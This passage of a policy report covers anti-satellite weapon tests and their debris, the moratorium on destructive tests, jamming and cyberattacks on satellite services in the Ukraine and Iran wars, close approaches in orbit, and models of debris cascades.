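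Most fragments of Fengyun-1C never come down to air that thick. According to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025), the Chinese test and an accidental satellite collision in 2009 together more than doubled the number of cataloged objects below 1,000 km.

Altitude may also affect how many fragments trackers catalog in the first place. A standard NASA formula estimates the number of pieces longer than L meters from a shattered mass of M kilograms:

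N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

The formula predicts about 735 pieces 10 cm or longer from a 750 kg mass, whatever the altitude. Trackers cataloged only 130 from Microsat-R, probably in part because many fell before anyone could determine their orbits. They cataloged nearly five times the predicted number from Fengyun-1C. The Chinese interceptor reportedly weighed 600 kg, but adding its mass raises the estimate only to about 1,140, so altitude and mass do not fully explain the difference between the two tests.

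Governments have been poor at predicting how long debris from their own or their rivals' tests would last. India's forecast for its own test and the US forecast for Russia's both leaned in the direction that suited the government making the forecast. Indian officials said that all the debris from Microsat-R would be down within 45 days. More than 70 percent of the larger fragments were still in orbit after 45 days, and Thiele and Boley counted 57 cataloged pieces more than four months after the test. The Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) says the debris took over three years to come down completely. After the Russian test, US Space Command expected the debris to stay in orbit for years and potentially decades, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*.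 More than 96 percent of the cataloged pieces had fallen by February 2024, although a few were still in orbit in 2026.

### What a hit proves

The tests confirm that armor can do little to protect a satellite. Thiele and Boley modeled the Indian collision with a kill vehicle of only about 10 kg and an impact energy of 130 megajoules, which implies a speed of about 5 km/s. That is roughly 176 joules per gram of satellite, and NASA's model treats a satellite as shattered above 40 joules per gram. The same energy could have shattered a satellite of more than three tonnes. Goodman and others who think attack is easier than defense are right on this point.

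The tests are weaker evidence of how an attack would go in a war. Every satellite in the table belonged to the country that attacked it, so the testers knew its path, picked the day, and did not have to worry that it would dodge or that its owner would shoot back.

More countries may be able to hit a satellite than the four that have, because satellites are relatively easy targets, Matt Korda and Nivedita Raju argue in *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (Federation of American Scientists, August 2026). A satellite comes past on schedule, usually without decoys, while a missile-defense interceptor has to be ready at any moment and may have to pick out a warhead from decoys. As a rule of thumb, a missile can lift its payload to an altitude of about half its maximum range, so one with a range of 2,000 km could reach satellites at about 1,000 km.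 The attacker also needs good tracking data.

A first strike in space would probably target many satellites, far more than any test has. If each missile hits 80 percent of the time, ten missiles fired one at each of ten satellites would destroy all ten in only about 11 percent of attempts (0.8^10). With two missiles for each satellite, the figure rises to about 66 percent. Each country has destroyed too few satellites in tests to establish whether 80 percent is the right number for any modern weapon.

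An attacker also has to wait for a satellite in LEO to pass over the launcher's region before a missile can reach it. The Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) estimates that most LEO satellites do so daily or every few days. Aircraft and mobile launchers would shorten the wait. Soviet planners wanted an air-launched missile called Kontakt to attack at least 24 satellites within 36 hours, but the program stalled for lack of money in the 1990s. A former test pilot has described launches that ended in deliberate near misses, though it is unclear whether those launches happened.

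China has probably gone furthest in turning a test into a usable weapon. The US intelligence community judged in 2021 that China had fielded ground-based missiles for destroying satellites in LEO, and the US Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026) says the weapon tested in 2007 has evolved into an operational system. The 2007 test could not show how many satellites China could destroy in a day, because that depends on how many missiles and launchers it has.

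The evidence about attacks at GEO is mainly one launch that hit nothing. In May 2013, China launched what the Chinese Academy of Sciences described as a scientific experiment, which released barium powder above 10,000 km. US Strategic Command said the rocket seemed to have flown nearly to GEO, and an analysis of its path puts its peak at about 30,000 km. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), the public evidence fits a weapon test better than a scientific experiment. The analyst Wang Ting thought the most likely targets for such a weapon were American early-warning satellites over Asia. However, the foundation regards any Chinese missile for those altitudes as experimental, and almost no existing missile-defense interceptor could reach them. A successful strike at 865 km is therefore poor evidence that China could disable the United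 States' missile-warning satellites.

### The moratorium and the states outside it

The Arms Control Association's *Russian ASAT Test Creates Massive Debris* reports that after the Russian test, the Secure World Foundation called on all four testing states to stop creating debris in this way. On April 18, 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent missiles, and other governments made similar pledges over the following months. Later that year, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution against such tests by a wide majority. Of the four testing states, only the United States supported it. China and Russia were among the nine states that voted against it, and India was among the nine that abstained.

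The United States gave up little by making the pledge. According to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), the pledge formalized a policy that Washington had followed implicitly since 2008. That year, the US Navy also showed that an SM-3 could destroy a satellite after a "one-time software modification". The Navy modified three missiles, but a rival cannot verify that it has not modified others. The United States also has larger ground-based interceptors that could probably reach satellites. Brett (2026) explains in *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet* that this gives the country a latent anti-satellite capability without an acknowledged anti-satellite weapon.

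China and Russia have grounds to see the proposal as one-sided. When the United States made its pledge, it criticized their tests but did not mention its own or India's. Some states argued in UN talks in July 2026 that a ban on testing is too narrow because it leaves governments free to develop, deploy and use the weapons, and does not address weapons based in space. Missile defense makes agreement harder. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that had limited American and Russian defenses, and its plans for interceptors in orbit have increased concern that the United States could weaken the Chinese and Russian nuclear deterrents. Because missile defense and anti-satellite missiles use the same technology, a limit on anti-satellite missiles can look like a first step toward limiting missile defense or a way to avoid limiting it.

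The Secure World Foundation thinks a main motive for India's 2019 test was to avoid being shut out by a future ban after others had already tested. A state with that motive should find a ban easier to accept once it has tested, but India abstained three years later.

Korda and Raju think that states would give up little by accepting a ban on destructive tests. Such a test can harm the tester's own satellites and its friends', and everyone knows who did it. Rivals already know from parades and combat what each other's interceptors can do. Engineers can also check a weapon in simulation or against a missile, which is harder to hit than a satellite. They add that the United States would hardly have made its pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime.

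A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019) put more weight on testing, arguing that a country's capabilities change significantly when it tests a technology, whatever it could have done before. India's failed first attempt and the Soviet Union's many misses give this some support. But the best evidence, China's record, favors Korda and Raju. China has tested its anti-satellite missiles more than a dozen times since 2005, and only the 2007 test left long-lived debris. In several later tests it seems to have aimed at ballistic missiles, whose wreckage falls back to Earth because they never reach orbital speed. China went from a single destructive test to a fielded weapon this way, and a ban like the American one would have allowed every test after 2007.

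A ban of this kind would therefore protect the orbital environment but do little to limit the weapons. In the first section's model of first-strike stability, a test ban barely changes what a government could gain by blinding its rival or lose by being blinded. It might slightly lower each side's estimate of the chance of attack, if a government that stops testing also seems less likely to strike.

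Public pressure may already have achieved part of what a treaty would. Brian Weeden wrote in The Space Review in 2014 that international anger over China's Fengyun-1C test, and the American shoot-down a year later, had arguably changed China's behavior. The United States, India and Russia have all destroyed satellites since the Chinese test, each below 500 km. The Space Review's *The case for a kinetic anti-satellite test ban* proposes that the United States and China ban direct-ascent tests at high altitude. This would target the worst debris and roughly match what governments already do, but it would still permit tests like India's, which left fragments across most of low Earth orbit for months.

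### Firing from orbit

The newest test falls outside the American pledge because the weapon was not fired from the ground. In late October 2026, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026) calls it the first publicly known demonstration of its kind. Nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit the missile. Radar data from the tracking company LeoLabs show that the satellite made several small altitude changes around that time. Independent observers noticed that its path lined up with a reported missile test from Taiyuan on October 31, but Trevithick (2026), in *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor*, notes that the connection is unconfirmed.

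A Russian satellite had already released an object at about 250 km/h in 2017, and another released one at about 700 km/h in 2020. The United States called the 2020 release an anti-satellite weapon test. Neither object had a known target, and both were much slower than the interceptors that have destroyed satellites.

American officials see the Chinese interceptor as a threat to satellites as well as missiles. A defense against missiles from anywhere on Earth would need thousands of interceptors in orbit, because each one is over any given place only briefly. An attacker targeting a particular satellite can wait until an interceptor is in the right position, so would need far fewer. The satellite's owner might also get less warning, since there would be no rocket launch to detect.

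Two months before the test, Korda and Raju had suggested that states extend a ban to every test that creates debris, including tests that use weapons in orbit. The United States would have its own reasons to hesitate, because its Golden Dome missile-defense program is meant to put hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit, and the Space Force hopes to begin testing them in 2028. Even the broader ban might allow both countries to keep testing interceptors against missiles, as long as the collisions left no debris in orbit, and they could later aim the same interceptors at satellites.

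## Interference with satellites in war and peacetime

Weapons tests have left a lot of debris in low orbits, but states at war have mostly attacked each other's satellite signals, software and ground equipment. The best-documented attack of this kind took place in the first hours of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Viasat and Starlink in Ukraine

The American company Viasat sold broadband across Europe through KA-SAT, a satellite in GEO. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), attackers got into the ground network through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in remotely, and moved from there to the part of the network that controls customers' modems. At about 03:02 UTC on February 24, 2022, modems inside Ukraine started flooding the network with traffic, which made it hard for other users to stay connected. Starting at 04:15,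 large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes, because the attackers had sent them ordinary management commands that overwrote key data in their memory.

The attack cut off most of the service's active modems in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere, including some that monitored German wind turbines. It did not affect the satellite, and government customers on the same satellite kept their service. A factory reset could restore a modem, but replacing it was often quicker, and within five weeks Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to its distributors. Further attacks on the network continued for many weeks, according to the summary of *Defending KA-SAT*, a talk Viasat gave at the DEF CON hacker conference. The United States, the European Union and Britain all blamed Russia.

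This attack was non-destructive, but it was not reversible the way jamming is, because a Viasat customer stayed offline until someone reset or replaced the modem. Its military value is uncertain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first spoke of a huge loss in communications, but later told journalist Kim Zetter that the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept satellite links as a backup.

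Two days after the attack, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink terminals, according to *Extending the Battlespace to Space* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Starlink, a megaconstellation in LEO run by Musk's company SpaceX, soon carried much of the Ukrainian army's traffic. In early March, Musk said that someone had jammed terminals near the fighting for hours at a time and that a software update had bypassed the jamming. Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, said in April that SpaceX had fixed the problem within a day of the first press reports, far faster than the Pentagon could have.

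Interference with Starlink continued after the fixes. In May 2024, The New York Times reported that Ukrainian units near Kharkiv had lost Starlink service or found it too slow to use as Russian troops attacked across the border. Fedorov said that Russia was testing new ways of disrupting it. Those outages were local, but losing service during an assault can leave a brigade unable to direct its drones, so Russia could get the disruption it needed on one stretch of the front without disabling any satellites.

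Russian troops have used Starlink too, so an attack on the whole network would have deprived them of the service as well. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation cited an analysis that counted 161 cyber incidents involving space systems in the Ukraine war between 2022 and 2025, with targets on both sides. Some of the attackers were amateurs. After the radar-satellite company ICEYE agreed to supply Ukraine with images, a group of Russian "hacktivists" called for attacks on ICEYE but circulated information about the European Space Agency, a separate organization.

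### Navigation signals

A jammer near a receiver can easily disrupt satellite navigation because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. A GPS satellite is about 20,200 km up. A jammer 20 km from the receiver is roughly 1,000 times closer, so each watt it transmits arrives about a million times stronger, if no hills are in the way. This gives the jammer a large advantage, even though receivers can filter out some of the noise. The jammer's signal also weakens with distance, so one transmitter cannot drown out GPS over a continent.

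States also interfere with satellite signals in peacetime. Breaking Defense reports that the European Commission has rebuked Russia for jamming GPS in the Baltic region, which disrupts civil aviation, and that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, has condemned Russia and North Korea for jamming satellites. Russia also jams signals on its own territory to protect important sites and people.

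Spoofing used to require unusual skill. In January 2026, Iran used it against Starlink during anti-government protests. Starlink dishes are harder to jam than GPS receivers because they listen mainly in the direction of their satellite, but they also use GPS to work out where they are. When Iran spoofed the GPS signal, the dishes could no longer establish their position, and most Iranians who depended on Starlink lost access. Samson said a fix followed fairly quickly.

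### The Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Iranian jamming and spoofing disrupted more than 1,100 commercial ships on the first day, according to The Space Review, and Iran moved part of its own military navigation to BeiDou, China's equivalent of GPS. Between then and the end of April, interference cut Starlink connectivity in the region by as much as 80 percent, according to an estimate in another Space Review article. This peak figure does not measure how long users went without service. It is very unlikely that Iran had any jammers in orbit, according to the same article.

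During the war with Iran, American commanders announced that they had achieved "space superiority". A former Pentagon space official said in Breaking Defense's *How US military space operators are likely aiding the fight in Iran* (2026) that this probably meant jamming the satellite communications Iran might be using. The United States also attacked ground stations, and according to The Spectator, its first targets included Iran's main satellite control center at Mahdasht and newer stations at Salmas and Chenaran. Iran owned an estimated 14 to 17 satellites, and nobody has reported an American attack on any of them in orbit. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) found that in every cyberattack it could identify, the intruders had come in through ground systems or office networks rather than through satellites.

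Iran still got satellite images of its enemies from Russia and China. Samson concluded that the United States had not achieved space superiority by its own definition, which includes denying the enemy the use of space. Kari Bingen of CSIS prefers a looser definition, in which a force controls space services in one area for long enough to get the result it wants on the battlefield.

Iran received some of its help from companies. *From Imagery to Targeting* (Lieber Institute, 2026) describes how MizarVision, a Chinese firm, published images and analysis of American force movements, while the American company Planet delayed releasing its images of the conflict, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days. Press reports cited by Duveiller (2026) allege that Iran bought access to a Chinese satellite, TEE-01B, and used it to aim attacks on US bases. Emposat, the Chinese company whose ground stations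 reportedly served the satellite, denied knowing about this.

If the reports are right, bombing Iran's ground stations could not have solved the problem. Clayton Swope of CSIS pointed out that the sale reportedly included access to ground stations around the world, and that an operator might control such a satellite from a laptop in a country outside the war. Equipment in neutral countries was supporting the American side, so Iranian forces struck data centers elsewhere in the Middle East and, Swope believed, a ground station belonging to the satellite operator SES.

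### Close approaches in orbit

In peacetime, states also move their satellites close to those of other states. Engineers call these maneuvers rendezvous and proximity operations, and most of the debate about them concerns geostationary orbit.

The best-known case is from January 2022, when China's Shijian-21 (SJ-21) towed a dead navigation satellite out of GEO. The Space Review's *A review of Chinese counterspace activities* treats the episode as a demonstration that China can hide a spacecraft among the discarded satellites above GEO and bring it back to seize a target. But the target belonged to China, and a working satellite could fire its thrusters to get away. Its owner would also probably notice the approach. The American company Northrop Grumman had already moved one satellite with another in 2020, on a civil mission, according to The Straits Times.

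SJ-21's meetings with SJ-25 in 2025 were harder to interpret. Samson said one maneuver then used about six years' worth of fuel, more than any commercial operator would normally use. The obvious explanation is the refueling that probably took place.

Most Chinese satellites in GEO are much less active. In a CSIS study covering ten years, Madeleine Chang found that 85 percent stayed where they were. Some of the rest park beside another satellite for a while and then move on, while others, such as Shijian-23, drift along the belt without stopping. A parked satellite can intercept one neighbor's transmissions for months, while a drifting one passes many satellites but can observe each only briefly.

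Russia's Luch satellites, the first of which was launched in 2014, park near other satellites in GEO. In 2018 Florence Parly, then France's defense minister, accused Russia of trying to intercept the communications of Athena-Fidus, a French-Italian military satellite that a Luch had approached the year before. The Secure World Foundation points out that some communications satellites in GEO do not encrypt their data, which makes this kind of spying more rewarding. The first Luch no longer moves between satellites in GEO, but Russia launched a second in 2023.

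The United States does the same with its GSSAP inspection satellites. It recently launched the seventh and eighth, and plans successors that can refuel. Outsiders know less about the GSSAP satellites' movements because much of the public tracking data comes from American companies, which Samson said are happy to discuss what Russia and China are doing but say little about American satellites. A count of suspicious approaches based on this data will therefore make the United States look more restrained than it is.

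These maneuvers are ambiguous because inspection, repair and attack all start with a spacecraft matching another satellite's orbit, closing the distance and holding its position. An inspector then takes photographs, and a repair craft docks. Trevithick and Altman (2026) explain in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that an attacker could grab the satellite and tow it away, spray something over its lenses or solar panels, jam it from close range or ram it. Once the intention becomes clear, the owner might have only minutes before the damage occurs. Practice makes the problem worse, because a country that rehearses docking with its own satellites also learns how to approach someone else's. In LEO, five Chinese satellites have maneuvered within a kilometer of one another, and two of them came within meters.

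An American general called the Chinese exercise "dogfighting". Samson objects to the term, partly because it implies a hostile purpose that nobody has established.

Swope suggests that a better test for LEO than closeness is whether a satellite shares an orbital plane with a rival's. Satellites in different planes may be close only for a moment, since they cross paths at several kilometers per second. Matching planes takes a lot of fuel, and few operators have a peaceful reason to do it. Russia launched five satellites in April 2026, and by late May four of them were in the plane of an ICEYE satellite whose images support Ukraine. Swope found it hard to see this as anything but threatening, though he did not know whether Russia meant to attack, experiment with radar interference or only send a message. The test does not help in GEO, where nearly every active satellite is close to the plane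 of the equator.

### Why no state has destroyed a rival's satellite

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of one state destroying another's satellite. China's orbital interceptor, the newest weapon, fired toward a missile that China had launched, and two of Reuters' sources said the test left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. States have shown this restraint despite having weapons, including missiles. The United States also acknowledged in September that it had deployed weapons in orbit, according to Scripps News' *US acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026), although it gave no details.

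Analysts usually give three reasons why states have not destroyed each other's satellites: they fear retaliation, they have not needed to, and they fear the debris. The cases support some of these explanations more than others.

The United States may have refrained from destroying Iran's satellites because doing so would have added little once American forces had bombed the ground stations and jammed the links. Fear of retaliation in orbit is an unlikely explanation, since Iran had no known way to retaliate there. Fear of debris would also have discouraged an attack, and this case does not show whether that or lack of need was the reason.

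The Chinese and Russian satellites that supplied Iran are a more revealing case, because Washington had a military reason to interfere with them. The former official who spoke to Breaking Defense said that the United States had not degraded them. Concern about debris cannot explain this, since dazzling a camera or jamming a downlink creates none. Most likely, Washington did not want to bring China or Russia into the war, which is deterrence in a broad sense. But the only evidence that the United States held back is one anonymous remark from the first weeks of the war, and a government that had quietly dazzled a Chinese satellite would not announce it.

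Russia had good reason to want Starlink disabled in Ukraine. Shooting down a few satellites out of thousands would have achieved almost nothing, and attacking American property in orbit might have drawn the United States into the war, so futility and deterrence could each explain Russia's restraint. ICEYE has a far smaller fleet, and each loss would matter more to Ukraine. Russia has apparently followed an ICEYE satellite without harming it, which suggests that deterrence is part of the explanation. Fear of debris is a less convincing reason in Russia's case, because it had blown up Cosmos 1408 only three months before the invasion. Iran's restraint toward Starlink in orbit is not evidence for any of these explanations, because Iran had no known means of hitting the satellites.

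Samson gives debris more weight, above all for China, which wants to use the same orbits for decades. This is plausible but untested in war. States have also refrained from openly crippling satellites by means that leave no debris, such as powerful lasers, but that may be because the technology isn't ready. General Chance Saltzman, then the head of the Space Force, told a congressional commission in 2025 that he expected that by the middle or end of the decade China would field lasers able to damage a satellite's structure (Defense One 2025).

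Whatever restrains states from destroying satellites has not stopped them from jamming satellite signals. Bingen doubts that anything will stop jamming, because it is too immediately useful to armies. Swope thinks the limit on what interference states tolerate is moving. During the Cold War, interfering with a satellite could look like preparation for nuclear war, and American-Soviet treaties protected the satellites that verified arms limits. Since then, governments have tried one kind of interference after another and suffered few consequences, which gives them reason to try other kinds.

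The wars so far have also been lopsided. Ukraine relied heavily on satellites, but others owned most of them. Russia depends on space less than the United States does. Iran had a handful of satellites and no way to attack American ones in orbit. No war has yet been fought between two states that both depend heavily on space and can destroy satellites. The temptation to strike first would be greatest in such a war.

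### China's preference for reversible weapons

A war between the United States and China is the most obvious case in which countries might interfere with each other's satellites. American forces in the Pacific would need satellites to find targets, guide weapons and communicate over great distances, and Bingen expects each side to try early on to degrade the other's space services. The U.S. Space Force says intelligence suggests that the Chinese military sees counterspace operations as a way to deter or counter American intervention in a regional war.

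Berge and co-authors argue in *Killing them softly* (2024) that China is acquiring more ways to threaten American satellites, while its own growing dependence on space encourages restraint. China has responded by strengthening deterrence, with both offensive weapons and more resilient satellite systems. It has also prioritized "soft-kill" weapons, such as jammers, which it can use earlier in a conflict with less risk of escalation. Berge and co-authors conclude that first-strike stability in space ranges from robust to tenuous depending on the weapon and the target, and that soft-kill attacks are harder to deter. Huntington (2025) also sees Chinese strategy shifting toward soft-kill weapons.

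Public evidence of how China would use its jammers is limited. Saltzman testified that the Chinese military routinely employs jammers against satellite communications, radars and navigation. The Secure World Foundation found signs that China has deployed such equipment, but no public evidence of its use in military operations. Both can be true if China jams only in exercises. Outsiders would then know what China practices, but little about when it would start jamming in an actual operation.

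The choice of weapon makes a large difference in the rough model of first strikes, in which a government attacks when g + ps > c. With the original values (g = 2, s = 4 and c = 5), a missile attack is worthwhile only if p, the chance of being attacked, is above three in four. Suppose jamming achieves a little less, so the gain g is 1.5, but the expected harm to the attacker, c, is only 1 because the rival is unlikely to escalate. Jamming is then worthwhile even if p is zero.

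Jamming can also give its victim a reason to strike first with missiles. Suppose the victim had put the chance of a destructive attack on its satellites at 50 percent. Its expected benefit from striking first was then 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, less than the expected loss of 5, so it would have waited. If it takes the jamming as the start of a larger attack and raises its estimate to 80 percent, the expected benefit rises to 5.2, which is more than the loss.

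## Models of orbital debris and what they say about restraint

Fear of debris is one reason analysts give for why no state has destroyed a rival's satellite. How much this fear should restrain a government depends on how quickly debris builds up, what it damages, and how much of the damaged property belongs to that government. Analysts can estimate some of these factors with models of the orbital environment.

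### How collisions could feed themselves

In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA worked out how collisions between satellites could create a belt of debris. Suppose two dead satellites collide at 10 km/s and shatter. Most of the fragments are small, but some are heavy enough to shatter another satellite. Air resistance eventually removes them, but at an altitude of 800 km this can take decades, while each fragment crosses the paths of many other objects. If the fragments from one breakup cause more than one further breakup, on average, before they fall, the amount of debris keeps growing even if nobody launches anything again. This cascade is now called Kessler syndrome.

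Crowding makes a cascade much more likely. If the number of objects in a region doubles, each object has twice as many others to hit, and there are twice as many objects, so collisions become four times as frequent. With n objects per cubic kilometer, the collision rate per cubic kilometer is

½ n² A v

where A is the area within which two objects hit each other and v is their relative speed.

Estimates for 1976 and 2026 fit this rule fairly well. Kessler and Cour-Palais put the collision rate at 0.013 a year for the 3,866 objects in orbit in 1976. *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (García-Pelayo, Fernández de la Cigoña and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.257 a year for the 16,054 tracked objects that could not maneuver in May 2026. The number of objects rose about fourfold and the collision rate about twentyfold, compared with the 17-fold rise the square rule predicts.

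A source-sink model adds the processes that put objects into orbit and subtracts the ones that remove them. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025), a research note by Fin Moorhouse of an institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI, uses a simple version:

dN/dt = L − λN + βN²

N is the number of objects in LEO, and dN/dt is how fast N changes. L is the number of objects launched each year. λ is the share that leaves orbit each year because drag or operators bring them down. β determines how many new objects collisions create, and depends on how often objects collide and how many fragments result.

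Removals grow in proportion to N, and collisions in proportion to N². Once N passes λ/β, collisions create objects faster than they leave, and stopping all launches no longer reverses the growth. Launching too much can push N past that point. The equation has a stable level only if L is at most λ²/(4β).

With λ = 0.05 and β = 0.000001, the tipping point is 50,000 objects, and the highest sustainable launch rate is 625 objects a year. About 3,000 objects reached orbit in 2024. At that rate, the modeled stock grows from 20,000 objects to more than 200,000 by 2060. If 12 percent of objects left orbit each year instead of 5 percent, the stock would level off near 35,000. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how reliably operators dispose of old satellites.

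The value of β is also uncertain. With 20,000 objects in orbit, the model's β implies that collisions create 400 new objects a year. García-Pelayo and colleagues list eight confirmed collisions since 1991, which produced about 2,400 tracked fragments, or roughly 70 a year. Orbit was emptier for most of that period, but β still looks somewhat high. But nearly all of those fragments came from one crash in 2009, and another like it would double the total, so the record is too short to show whether β is too high.

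The equation also exaggerates the later stages of a cascade because it treats every object as equally large. If every object broke into k equal pieces, there would be k² times as many pairs, but each pair would be less likely to collide because the pieces are smaller, so collisions would rise by a factor of k^(4/3). Small pieces also fall out of orbit sooner and carry less energy, so a cascade eventually ends on its own.

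*Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) treats collisions as random events and shows that an unlucky run of them can start a cascade, as can the usual route of crossing a threshold.

### Large fragments and small ones

A fragment shatters a satellite if the impact energy reaches NASA's threshold of 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. At 10 km/s, each gram of fragment carries 50,000 joules, so a fragment can shatter a satellite 1,250 times its own mass. A 600-gram fragment could shatter a 750 kg satellite.

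Lewis and Kessler's *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* uses data from weapons tests, one accidental collision and laboratory impacts to estimate that a satellite's breakup typically produces about 112 fragments able to shatter another satellite of the same mass. A cascade can sustain itself if each of these fragments has about a 1-in-112 chance of hitting a satellite or rocket stage before it falls out of orbit.

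Much smaller pieces do most of the damage to working satellites. An aluminum ball 1 cm across weighs about 1.4 grams. At 10 km/s it carries 70,000 joules, about as much energy as 17 grams of TNT, and could shatter only a satellite of less than 2 kg. But according to eoPortal's *orbital debris*, a fragment of a few millimeters can disable part of a satellite, and one larger than 1 cm can disable all of it.

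Small fragments are also far more numerous. In NASA's model, reducing the minimum size tenfold gives about 50 times as many fragments. Forethought estimates that around 100 million fragments are between 1 mm and 1 cm, and that these cause more than 95 percent of mission-ending collisions. Existing systems generally cannot track anything smaller than 5 to 10 cm, so operators cannot dodge these fragments. Pieces between 1 and 10 cm are individually more dangerous but far less numerous.

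The two kinds of damage are connected because a satellite disabled by a small fragment can no longer avoid a large one. *Narrow-Shell Stochasticity in Source-Sink Models of the Low Earth Orbit Environment* (2026) therefore counts collisions that disable a satellite separately from those that shatter it.

### What current models find

Lewis and Kessler compared the satellites and rocket stages in orbit in March 2025 with two thresholds. Above the "unstable" threshold, the number of fragments rises and then levels off, while above the "runaway" threshold it never levels off. The population exceeded the unstable threshold from about 420 to 1,000 km, and was at or above the runaway threshold from about 520 km upward. The updated model covers only orbits below 1,020 km. Within that range, only orbits from 800 to 1,000 km had passed the runaway threshold in 1999. The thresholds barely changed between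 the two calculations, so the difference comes almost entirely from new satellites.

These results assume that operators keep the number of satellites constant by replacing old ones, and they don't account for maneuvers to avoid collisions. This makes the finding less convincing near 550 km, where most satellites belong to Starlink and can maneuver, than at 800 km, where many objects are defunct. Lewis made the stronger claim in Scientific American that the amount of debris above 550 km would keep growing even if all launches stopped. Climate change makes the problem worse by cooling the upper atmosphere, which lowers its density and weakens drag.

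Other models also project growth in debris. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) expects collisions to increase debris in LEO even without further launches. If current trends continue, it projects that the long-term risk will reach four times its first target for sustainability, and that a cascade could develop over the next few centuries. In 2008, before any megaconstellation existed, NASA's J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson had already found instability in LEO.

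The collision record does not yet show a cascade. García-Pelayo and colleagues found almost the same collision rate for 2026 as for 2021, and call their results inconclusive on whether a cascade has begun. Their model predicts about 2.4 collisions between dead objects in the past decade, and the record contains three suspected collisions and no confirmed ones. Explosions and other breakups still produce more debris than collisions do. These findings are consistent with Lewis and Kessler, because growth that takes decades would hardly be visible in five years.

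A large expansion of industry could shorten that time. An industrial explosion is very fast growth in production once AI and robots can build more robots and factories. Moorhouse thinks Kessler syndrome is more likely than not within about ten years of such an explosion if cleanup and avoidance do not improve much and operators keep breaking traffic and disposal rules. If either condition changes, Moorhouse thinks it is less likely than not. Moorhouse's "wild guess" is a 25 percent chance of Kessler syndrome by 2100.

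### If satellites stopped maneuvering

Collisions are rare today partly because satellites maneuver to avoid them. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance maneuvers between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, calculated how soon a collision could occur if every satellite stopped maneuvering. Their "CRASH Clock" stood at 164 days in January 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026.

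The clock counts close passes that might be collisions, such as two satellites coming within 10 meters of each other. Roughly halving these distances raised the 2025 figure from 5.5 days to 23, and would put the 2026 figure at around ten days. Even with this stricter definition, the wait is much shorter than the four years that García-Pelayo and colleagues' rate implies for objects that already cannot maneuver.

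This matters in war because an enemy can stop satellites from maneuvering without shooting at them. An attack on a constellation's software might cause a collision within days or weeks, even if the attacker meant only to disable the satellites temporarily. Starlink satellites dodge autonomously, so they could probably keep doing so for a while without their ground stations, but they would still need recent data on where other objects were. *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026) applies a version of the clock to a case in which radiation disables satellites.

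Thiele and colleagues compare the first collision in low Earth orbit to a major oil spill. Operators could continue to use the orbit, but with a higher risk of damage, and a cascade would still take decades to centuries.

### Debris from one weapon among many satellites

Thiele and Boley estimated how dangerous a single test like India's would be in a more crowded orbit. They used NASA's breakup model to generate more than 300,000 fragments of at least 3 mm, and simulated a sample of them for up to three years as drag lowered their orbits. At each step, a fragment's chance of hitting a satellite was the local density of satellites, taken from a density map, multiplied by a satellite's area (10 square meters), the relative speed and the length of the step. If these chances add up to Λ expected hits, the probability of at least one hit is 1 − e^(−Λ).

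The probability was about 8 percent with the roughly 3,000 satellites of 2019. It was 38 percent with 12,000 satellites and around 90 percent with 65,000, about the number that four planned constellations would contain. The table breaks down the 65,000-satellite case by fragment size. It also gives results from a simpler model in which fragments stay up longer, which better matches how slowly India's debris fell.

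| Size of fragment | Chance of at least one hit, NASA model | Chance of at least one hit, longer-lived fragments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm to 1 cm | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Over 1 cm | 28% | 94% |
| Over 5 cm | 5% | 17% |
| Over 10 cm | 2% | 5% |

These percentages apply to the whole fleet. A 28 percent chance of at least one hit corresponds to an average of 0.33 hits among 65,000 satellites. The longer-lived fragments would hit satellites about 23 times, but most of these hits would be by pieces under 1 cm, and many would not disable a satellite. The simulations exclude evasive maneuvers and any further collisions the hits might cause. Still, a single low-altitude test would do very little damage to a megaconstellation.

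Destroying a heavier target in a higher orbit creates a greater risk of collisions. For a test like Russia's in 2021, the NASA model gives about nine times as many expected hits by debris larger than 10 cm.

### Crossing LEO on the way out

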